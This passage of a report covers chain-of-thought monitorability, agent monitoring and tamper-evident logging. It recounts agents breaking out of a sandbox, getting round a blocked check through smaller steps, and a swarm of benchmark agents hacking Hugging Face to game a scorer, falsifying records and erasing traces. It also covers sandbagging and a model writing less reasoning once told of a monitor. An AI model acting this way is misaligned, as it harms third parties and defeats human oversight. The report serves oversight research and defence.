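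A monitor doesn't need a chain of thought to be completely faithful to the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). This is easy to run, but it doesn't test whether a monitor would catch misbehavior.

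### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests monitors more directly. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. The tests comprise 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the agent's behaviour.
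- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can measure independently whether the agent did something, such as cheating on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict the result.

The score combines both kinds of error. If *m* is the monitor's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate, the score is

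(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how rare misbehaviour is, so the payment check with a 5% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate would score 0.93, even though most of its alarms were false. A good score therefore shows that the monitor has usable evidence, but an operator still has to work out how many false alarms the monitor would produce.

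In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. However, monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was reasoning about pleasing the user.

To study how a model's size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose computing budgets differed by a factor of about 100. A larger model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers, so it may write down less of that reasoning. When OpenAI compared models at the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer could choose the smaller model, but it would cost more to run and be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited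 because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Monitors gained more from the reasoning the agent wrote before replying than from the reply itself. An investigator could use this method only on suspicious runs to limit the extra computation. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

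OpenAI later released datasets and code from this work so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added results for several earlier models to those models' system cards.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training can reduce monitorability if it rewards or penalizes a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails a test. It writes that it will change the test instead, and does so. If an automated grader reads this and lowers the agent's score, the agent could avoid the penalty in future by not cheating or by not writing about it. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce an agent that cheats without revealing it in its chain of thought.

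OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from scoring the chain of thought. It compares the reasoning to a private space where a model can think without punishment, meaning that the reasoning should not affect training rewards. OpenAI's monitors still read the reasoning.

OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models, and presented evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Outside review is useful here because a developer has an interest in concluding that its mistake did no harm.

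Hiding a model's reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answers, so training a model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Monitoring can add to the problem, because if developers read the reasoning to find cheating and then fix the tasks that allowed it, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the reasoning didn't reveal.

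### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests behind this statement.

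Much of the decline comes from Astra's shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared among the longer ones. The gap remained in two sets of tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. In those, Astra tended to justify its answer with a reason that looked independent, without mentioning what had influenced it.

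Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but a higher score doesn't always mean better behaviour. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
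| Followed such an instruction (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after an instruction to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. The instructions were harmless, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters, but a model that can follow them may also be able to keep incriminating words out. OpenAI's earlier article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the lack of this ability as good for safety, but Astra has weakened that reassurance.

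The result in the third row weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. If Astra can solve a problem without writing anything down when the same problem takes a person half an hour, more kinds of misconduct may leave no trace in its written reasoning. The UK institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. The institute also didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

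In one test, OpenAI instructed the model Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra hadn't been told about it. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to avoid it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also checked Astra's actions still caught them all.

In one reassuring test, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems during a programming task, choosing problems that Astra couldn't solve without written reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected this. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misconduct that needs little reasoning.

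OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better behaved overall. The last row of the table supports the second claim, but OpenAI's own monitor produced the flags counted there, so some of the fall could be misbehaviour that has become harder to detect. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had written of a possible test, though a model might recognise a test without writing so.

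The cause of the change is unknown. In 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but warned that larger runs might reduce it. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes in the model's architecture didn't cause the increased control.

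Architecture could still matter for later models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can take more consecutive steps before it has to write anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

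OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that its models behave well outside training. It hasn't published the limit. It is also investigating alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activations.

### Reviewing coding sessions afterwards

OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' coding agents for months before it released Astra. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitoring system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete sequences of an agent's work. No real conversation triggered the highest alert, which OpenAI reserves for signs of coherent scheming. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that triggered a moderate alert, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system.

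A thousand alerts over five months is a manageable number. If each conversation counts as one trajectory, that is at most about one alert per 10,000 conversations. The number of problems the monitor missed is harder to establish. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how well the monitor detects subtle misconduct. Likewise, the absence of top-level alerts could mean that no agent was scheming or that the monitor failed to recognise it.

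This review happened after the agent had acted, so it was part of the traceability layer and not a validation checkpoint. If an agent uploads a private file during a session and the monitor reads the session later, staff can't prevent the upload, but they can delete the copy, cancel the agent's credentials and look for similar cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that shorter delays might eventually allow the system to check actions before they run.

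Because the monitor reviews actions after they happen, it can take into account how a series of them ended, which a checkpoint before each action can't, and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when employees began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. It was much more persistent than earlier models, which usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction.

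In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on a public website. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but not in time to keep the results private, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

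The second case shows why checking each action may not be enough. It developed roughly as follows:

1. A user asked the model to solve a problem.
2. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private.
3. It tried to get those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation.
4. An automated check recognised something forbidden in one of its actions and blocked it.
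5. The model continued with a series of smaller steps. The check didn't recognise any of them as forbidden, although together they had the effect that it was meant to prevent.

The user had authorised the model to solve the problem, but not to take someone else's answer. A reviewer who saw only one of the later steps would have had little reason to object, but with all five in view could connect the later steps to the refusal and recognise that the model was still pursuing the same forbidden result.

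The model wrote, in both its reasoning text and its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get around the check, which would have settled any remaining doubt about its purpose. Without such a statement, a series of odd steps after a refusal could be a clumsy attempt to find a permitted method. This was a favourable case for monitoring, but a model that wrote as little as Astra sometimes does might have left only its actions as evidence.

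A fixed rule can account for earlier steps if its designer knows what to count, as with the running total for Jane's monthly limit. But no obvious quantity measures how close an agent has come to getting around a refusal. Claude Code's limit on consecutive blocks would help with an agent that keeps failing, but not with one whose next attempt gets through.

Persistence also makes each check weaker than its error rate suggests. Suppose a check misses 17% of forbidden actions, which was Anthropic's figure for overeager ones, and an agent makes ten attempts. If the check judged each attempt independently, the chance that at least one would get through is

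1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

False alarms also disrupt harmless work. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 1,000 acceptable actions has about a 98% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower, but a check that works well in a short session may be both too weak and too disruptive in a long one.

### The pause and the new monitor

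After incidents like these, OpenAI paused its employees' access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models became worse at this during long runs. It also made the agent's actions easier for users to inspect.

The main new safeguard was a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This is closer to a validation checkpoint than a review of finished sessions is, because a pause can prevent later steps. In the second case, it might have stopped the model partway through step 5. It doesn't guarantee that every action passes a check before it runs, so a single step could still do harm before the pause.

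Reviewing whole trajectories also takes more computing. If a monitor reread everything after each of 1,000 steps, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 steps in total, about 500 times as many as a check that read each step once. A practical system has to store earlier results, review less often, or use a first check that takes little computing to decide what to read in full.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the detection rates, so it is hard to know how much better the new system is. The replays also differed from the original runs, since the model could behave differently each time and OpenAI couldn't perfectly reconstruct the conditions.

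The severity judgements are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, but someone judging the model's intentions might have rated both cases more serious.

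OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It did not report a false alarm rate. That rate matters because the user has to deal with each pause and may start dismissing them out of habit, the way many users of coding agents approve prompts.

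### From an alert to a pause

OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. It extended the coverage after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. In September, OpenAI added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

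In OpenAI's system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The investigators check the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

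OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system surfaced its activity. At one action every ten seconds, that would be 360 more actions.

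An alert also has to receive the right priority. The system card describes tests in which OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage during ordinary coding work. OpenAI caught nearly all of it using a specialised monitor with access to the full trajectory and a threshold that allowed many false alarms. The production system was less reliable because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the priority level that pages the security team. In those cases, a problem might wait in a queue even though the record contained the evidence.

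Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch. When OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, the first stage of the production monitor caught almost none of these answers. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model is hiding its knowledge or doesn't know, so an action record can't distinguish the two without evidence from the model's reasoning or internal states.

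Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of the sabotage tests, Astra described a forbidden change as a permitted, narrow test and carried on with genuine work around it. The specialised monitor saw both the description and the action but accepted the description. Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of mistake by hiding the agent's messages from its classifier.

The two companies' designs can be combined. An agent's admission that it is avoiding a restriction is good evidence against it, because it has little reason to invent such an admission. Its claim to have permission is much weaker evidence, since a mistaken or dishonest agent could write the same thing. An operator could run one check that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and another that also reads the agent's reasoning. Either check could stop the agent, and neither could overrule the other.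 The second check could catch admissions without letting the agent's reasoning influence the first, although the operator would have to deal with false alarms from both.

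## Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack from logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, while Hugging Face had evidence of what the agents did to its systems. Separate teams reconstructed the attack from each set of records, so the incident shows what investigators can establish from different records of the same events.

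### How the attack developed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the flag can't be retrieved this way in 30% to 40% of the programs, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, put together a chronology from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, add detail for the days of the attack:

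- In May, agents discovered that they could write files to Artifactory, the server from which they installed software, and began leaving each other notes there.
- On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.
- On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw and replaced the server, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents taking ExploitGym found another way to leave messages on the server and set up a new message board.
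- On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
- On 11 July, agents used a malicious dataset to read files on a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon they were running their own code there.
- Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest.
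- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible.
- On 20 July, OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

The starting date depends on what counts as the attack. Fortune (2026) gives 9 July, when the transcripts show an agent first looking for Hugging Face credentials.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

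### What the investigators received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. By the end, their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought.

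On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

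OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely author of six more. They estimate that the agents in their final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts record only a little over 90% of it. The second figure is uncertain because the sample is small. With 93 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

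The larger set changed their understanding of the attack. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

The record still had gaps. When a container (the isolated environment in which an agent runs) reset, the agent lost its recent memory and the transcript lost the same period. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they found the board. One agent sent two of the sampled messages during a lost period, and later mentioned in its reasoning that it had seen messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early. Agents also communicated through other services, and the earlier board was lost when OpenAI replaced the server in July.

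The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators therefore found points where an agent had seen a clock, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 steps later, 14:10, they placed the fifth step at 14:02:30. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to be clustered, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without one. If OpenAI had recorded a time with each action, the investigators wouldn't have needed these estimates.

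### Why the agents attacked

The investigators used an AI model to label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning. All 100 joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most agents, and the model could assign each one several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
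| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they consider the two motives hard to separate.

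Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving their tasks. They became interested in the scorer because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that it would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone who saw only their actions would have had trouble explaining why they broke into another company to get something they no longer needed.

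The transcripts also show that the agents often recognised they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections rarely changed what they did. In one exception, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first complied. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

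As admissions, these statements are fairly good evidence, although some agents gave no clear explanation of how the attack would help them.

### Too much text for people to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read all 1,300, or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits.

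The analysis agents were reportedly often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly.

Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

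Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it if it had.

The findings deserve different levels of trust. Investigators could check a quotation or the author of a message against the record. A claim that something almost never happened, such as an attempt to deceive humans, is much harder to check because it depends on the analysis agents having recognised every case. An early search for deception missed a class of tampering that a later, more specific search found.

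### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the attack on its systems. Its detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct what happened, the company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

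Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to extracts quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs in the sandboxes that the attackers had used, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with its own platform logs. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, but that together they gradually opened a route into the company's systems.

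The security training organisation SANS describes the events as polluted with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intruder. An investigator who took this material at face value might have searched for malware that was never there. It was sensible to check the attackers' logs against the platform's own, which came from a different source.

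This evidence worked well for measuring damage. Hugging Face could identify the credentials and internal datasets the attackers had reached, and it found no sign of tampering with public models. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of these technical details.

The same evidence revealed less about who had attacked and why. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible and thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one. Even after learning that the attack came from OpenAI, it wrote about "the agent", although the transcripts showed about 700 agents. Hugging Face correctly inferred that the purpose was to cheat the evaluation. It also inferred that the agent had expected to find the benchmark's solutions at Hugging Face. The transcripts partly support this, but they suggest that most agents focused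 more on the scorer.

A third reconstruction, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, used only public evidence. It reports many previously unknown behaviours. For example, the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation, which fits the motive that Wijk and colleagues found. It also reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. The researchers published their dataset, so others can check their conclusions without OpenAI's permission.

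### How independent the investigation was

The title of the METR report calls the investigation independent, but the limits on its scope, access and publication give reason to question that description. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' continuing attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it had responded well. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version.

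The investigators also acknowledge their own conflict of interest. They depend on good relations with AI companies, and they worried that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They write that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

METR's account of the terms addresses some of these concerns. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted the computing credits. The investigators were allowed to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stand by their conclusions and state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. OpenAI also invited them back twice to address gaps they had identified, and it confirmed through its own test that the first set of transcripts was far from complete.

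The report is therefore stronger evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Its main findings about the agents rest on a large body of data, which the investigators tested for completeness. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own report to judge how well the company prevented or handled the attack. The investigators did not see that report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

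### A record can be unchanged and still false

A tamper-evident log can show that a record has not changed since the system wrote it, but not that the record was true when written. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some falsified records. Such a log would have preserved those records unchanged, because they were already false when the system stored them.

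A search found no attempts by the agents to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer that could read their actions could presumably have read the reasoning too. The investigators suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about it because OpenAI does not train on the chain of thought. In this case, some of the action records were less trustworthy than the agents' written reasoning.

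### Linking records with a hash chain

A hash function calculates a digest like the one that protected Jane's payment. A hash chain uses such a function to make each record depend on all the earlier ones:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, H is the hash function, and *h*ᵢ is the value stored with the record. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀.

Suppose a log contains four payments of $12, $5, $30 and $8. For illustration, let H multiply the previous value by 10, add the payment, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97, with *h*₀ = 0. The first value is 12, and the second is 28, the remainder when 10 × 12 + 5 = 125 is divided by 97. The last column shows the result if someone changes the second payment to $7 and recalculates everything after it.

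| Record | Payment | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | $5, changed to $7 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | $30 | 19 | 39 |
| 4 | $8 | 4 | 10 |

If the forger changes the payment but leaves the stored values unchanged, an auditor who recalculates them gets 30 where the log has 28. If the forger also replaces the later values, the log is consistent, and only someone who knows that the last value used to be 4 can detect the change. Deleting the second payment has a similar effect, giving a final value of 53.

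Deleting the last payment is easier to hide because the remaining values, 12, 28 and 19, form a valid chain of three records. To detect the deletion, the auditor needs to know how many records there should be.

This simple function would be useless in practice because anyone could find a different payment that gives the same value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

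### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature can stop an outsider from replacing the whole chain. The system signs the latest value with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider can't produce a valid signature for an altered chain without the private key, but an operator who holds the key can.

The agents' message board shows other limits of signatures. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began signing important messages. At least 19 agents posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had posted the key, but nothing had established who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

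An outside witness can protect against tampering by the operator. The operator regularly sends the latest value in the chain to an independent organisation, which records it with the date. If the witness holds the value 4 and the operator later presents a log ending in 10, the witness can show that the log has changed, without ever seeing the payments. The witness can't detect changes made before it receives a value, so frequent reports are better. Several witnesses should compare the values they receive in case the operator sends them different versions.

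OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions that probably made it feasible to edit or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to do so and think it unlikely that agents altered much, but they couldn't rule it out. If an outside witness had held a dated hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from the attack had changed since.

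### Proving that one record belongs to a log

An auditor who wants to check one record in a long hash chain may have to recalculate thousands of values. A Merkle tree makes this quicker. For four records, the system calculates a hash for each, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then combines them in pairs and combines the results:

root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

Suppose a witness holds the root and the operator wants to prove that the third record is in the log. The operator supplies the record, *d*, and H(*a*, *b*). The auditor calculates *c* from the record, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and compares the answer with the root. The proof needs two hashes, one for each level of the tree.

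Each additional level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Sixteen levels can hold 65,536 records and 17 can hold 131,072, so a log of 70,000 records needs proofs of about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with SHA-256.

Such a proof could have helped with the 30 passages that OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish. If a witness had held the root of the transcripts since July, OpenAI could have proved that each passage came from the original records without releasing the rest. The system would have needed to hash each passage separately, since a proof for a whole transcript requires the whole transcript. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the 30 passages were typical.

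These methods detect some kinds of failure and not others:

| Method | Changed later | Deleted later | Never recorded | False when recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Yes, unless the forger recalculates the chain | Yes, with the same exception, but not at the end of the log | No | No |
| Hash chain with signatures | Yes, unless the forger has the key | Yes, with the same exception, but not always at the end | No | No |
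| Hash chain with an outside witness | Yes, for records the witness's value covers | Yes, for the same records | No | No |
| Merkle proof against a witnessed root | Yes, for the record being checked | Yes, if the auditor asks for that record | No | No |

The signed declarations of intent in Sato's draft have the same weakness in the last column.

Finding omissions and false entries requires a second record from an independent source. Wijk and colleagues could estimate what was missing from the transcripts because the message board existed separately. A company could similarly compare its agent's payment log with the bank's statement. A payment that appears only on the statement is missing from the log, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened. The comparison is weaker if the agent can write to both records, so it is best to keep at least one where the agent can't change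 it.

### Records that nobody reads in time

OpenAI held the most informative records of the attack but learned almost by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face for help revoking credentials that OpenAI's agents had used, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. This was nine days after agents first read files on Hugging Face's server.

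The agents had discussed the attack openly in their reasoning and on the board throughout, but OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI states in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had the information it needed to stop the attack while it was happening but failed to examine it.

Hugging Face had a smaller problem of the same kind. The attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend timing had slowed its response.

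The delay was much longer in a case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Nobody may have looked at the relevant records during that time, or somebody may have read them and taken weeks to investigate or report the findings. Better logging alone would not fix either problem. Continuous monitoring could shorten the first kind of delay, but the second depends on who has to be told and how soon.

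## The logging duty in the European Union's AI Act

Before the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face had decided for themselves what to record. The European Union's AI Act will make a log compulsory for some AI systems. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically, but the companies that build them can decide most of what the log contains.

### What Article 12 requires

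Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system usually falls under Annex I by performing a safety function in a product that needs outside assessment, such as a medical device. An agent that pays hosting bills or writes ordinary code falls under neither annex, so Article 12 doesn't apply to most of the agents discussed so far.

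The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, sets a design requirement that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A system with no logging function would not comply, even if its users kept careful notes by hand.

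According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, including to fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
- helping the provider monitor the system after putting it on the market;
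- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but for most systems it does not specify any fields that the log must contain.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. These systems must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could examine the image behind a false match. But the log need not contain the image of a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise, so it would be much less useful for measuring how often the system misses people.

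### Who keeps the logs

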